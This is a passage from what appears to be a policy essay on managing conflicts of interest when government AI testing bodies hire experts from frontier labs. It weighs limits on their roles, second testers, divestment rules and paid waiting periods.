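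Governments can also hire experts but restrict what they do. A recruit from Anthropic could explain to colleagues how its models work and help test a competitor's cyber defences, while someone else decided whether Anthropic's own safeguards were adequate. EFSA does much the same when it lets outside specialists give evidence but not draft the opinion. The approach fails in a very small team, where the person with the conflict may be the only one able to spot a flaw. Testing a competitor also creates a conflict of interest. A second tester helps with both problems, if the government can find one.

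The objection is therefore strongest against long bans on hiring from industry and long unpaid waiting periods, and much weaker against rules that require inspectors to disclose job talks early or have a second person check their work. A ban on owning shares falls in between, because the burden depends on how much the recruit owns. A government that wants senior people from frontier labs may have to give them time to sell. Governments could introduce the less burdensome rules now, while their testing bodies are small, and add paid waiting periods once they have legal access to models and enough inspectors to cover for those who leave.
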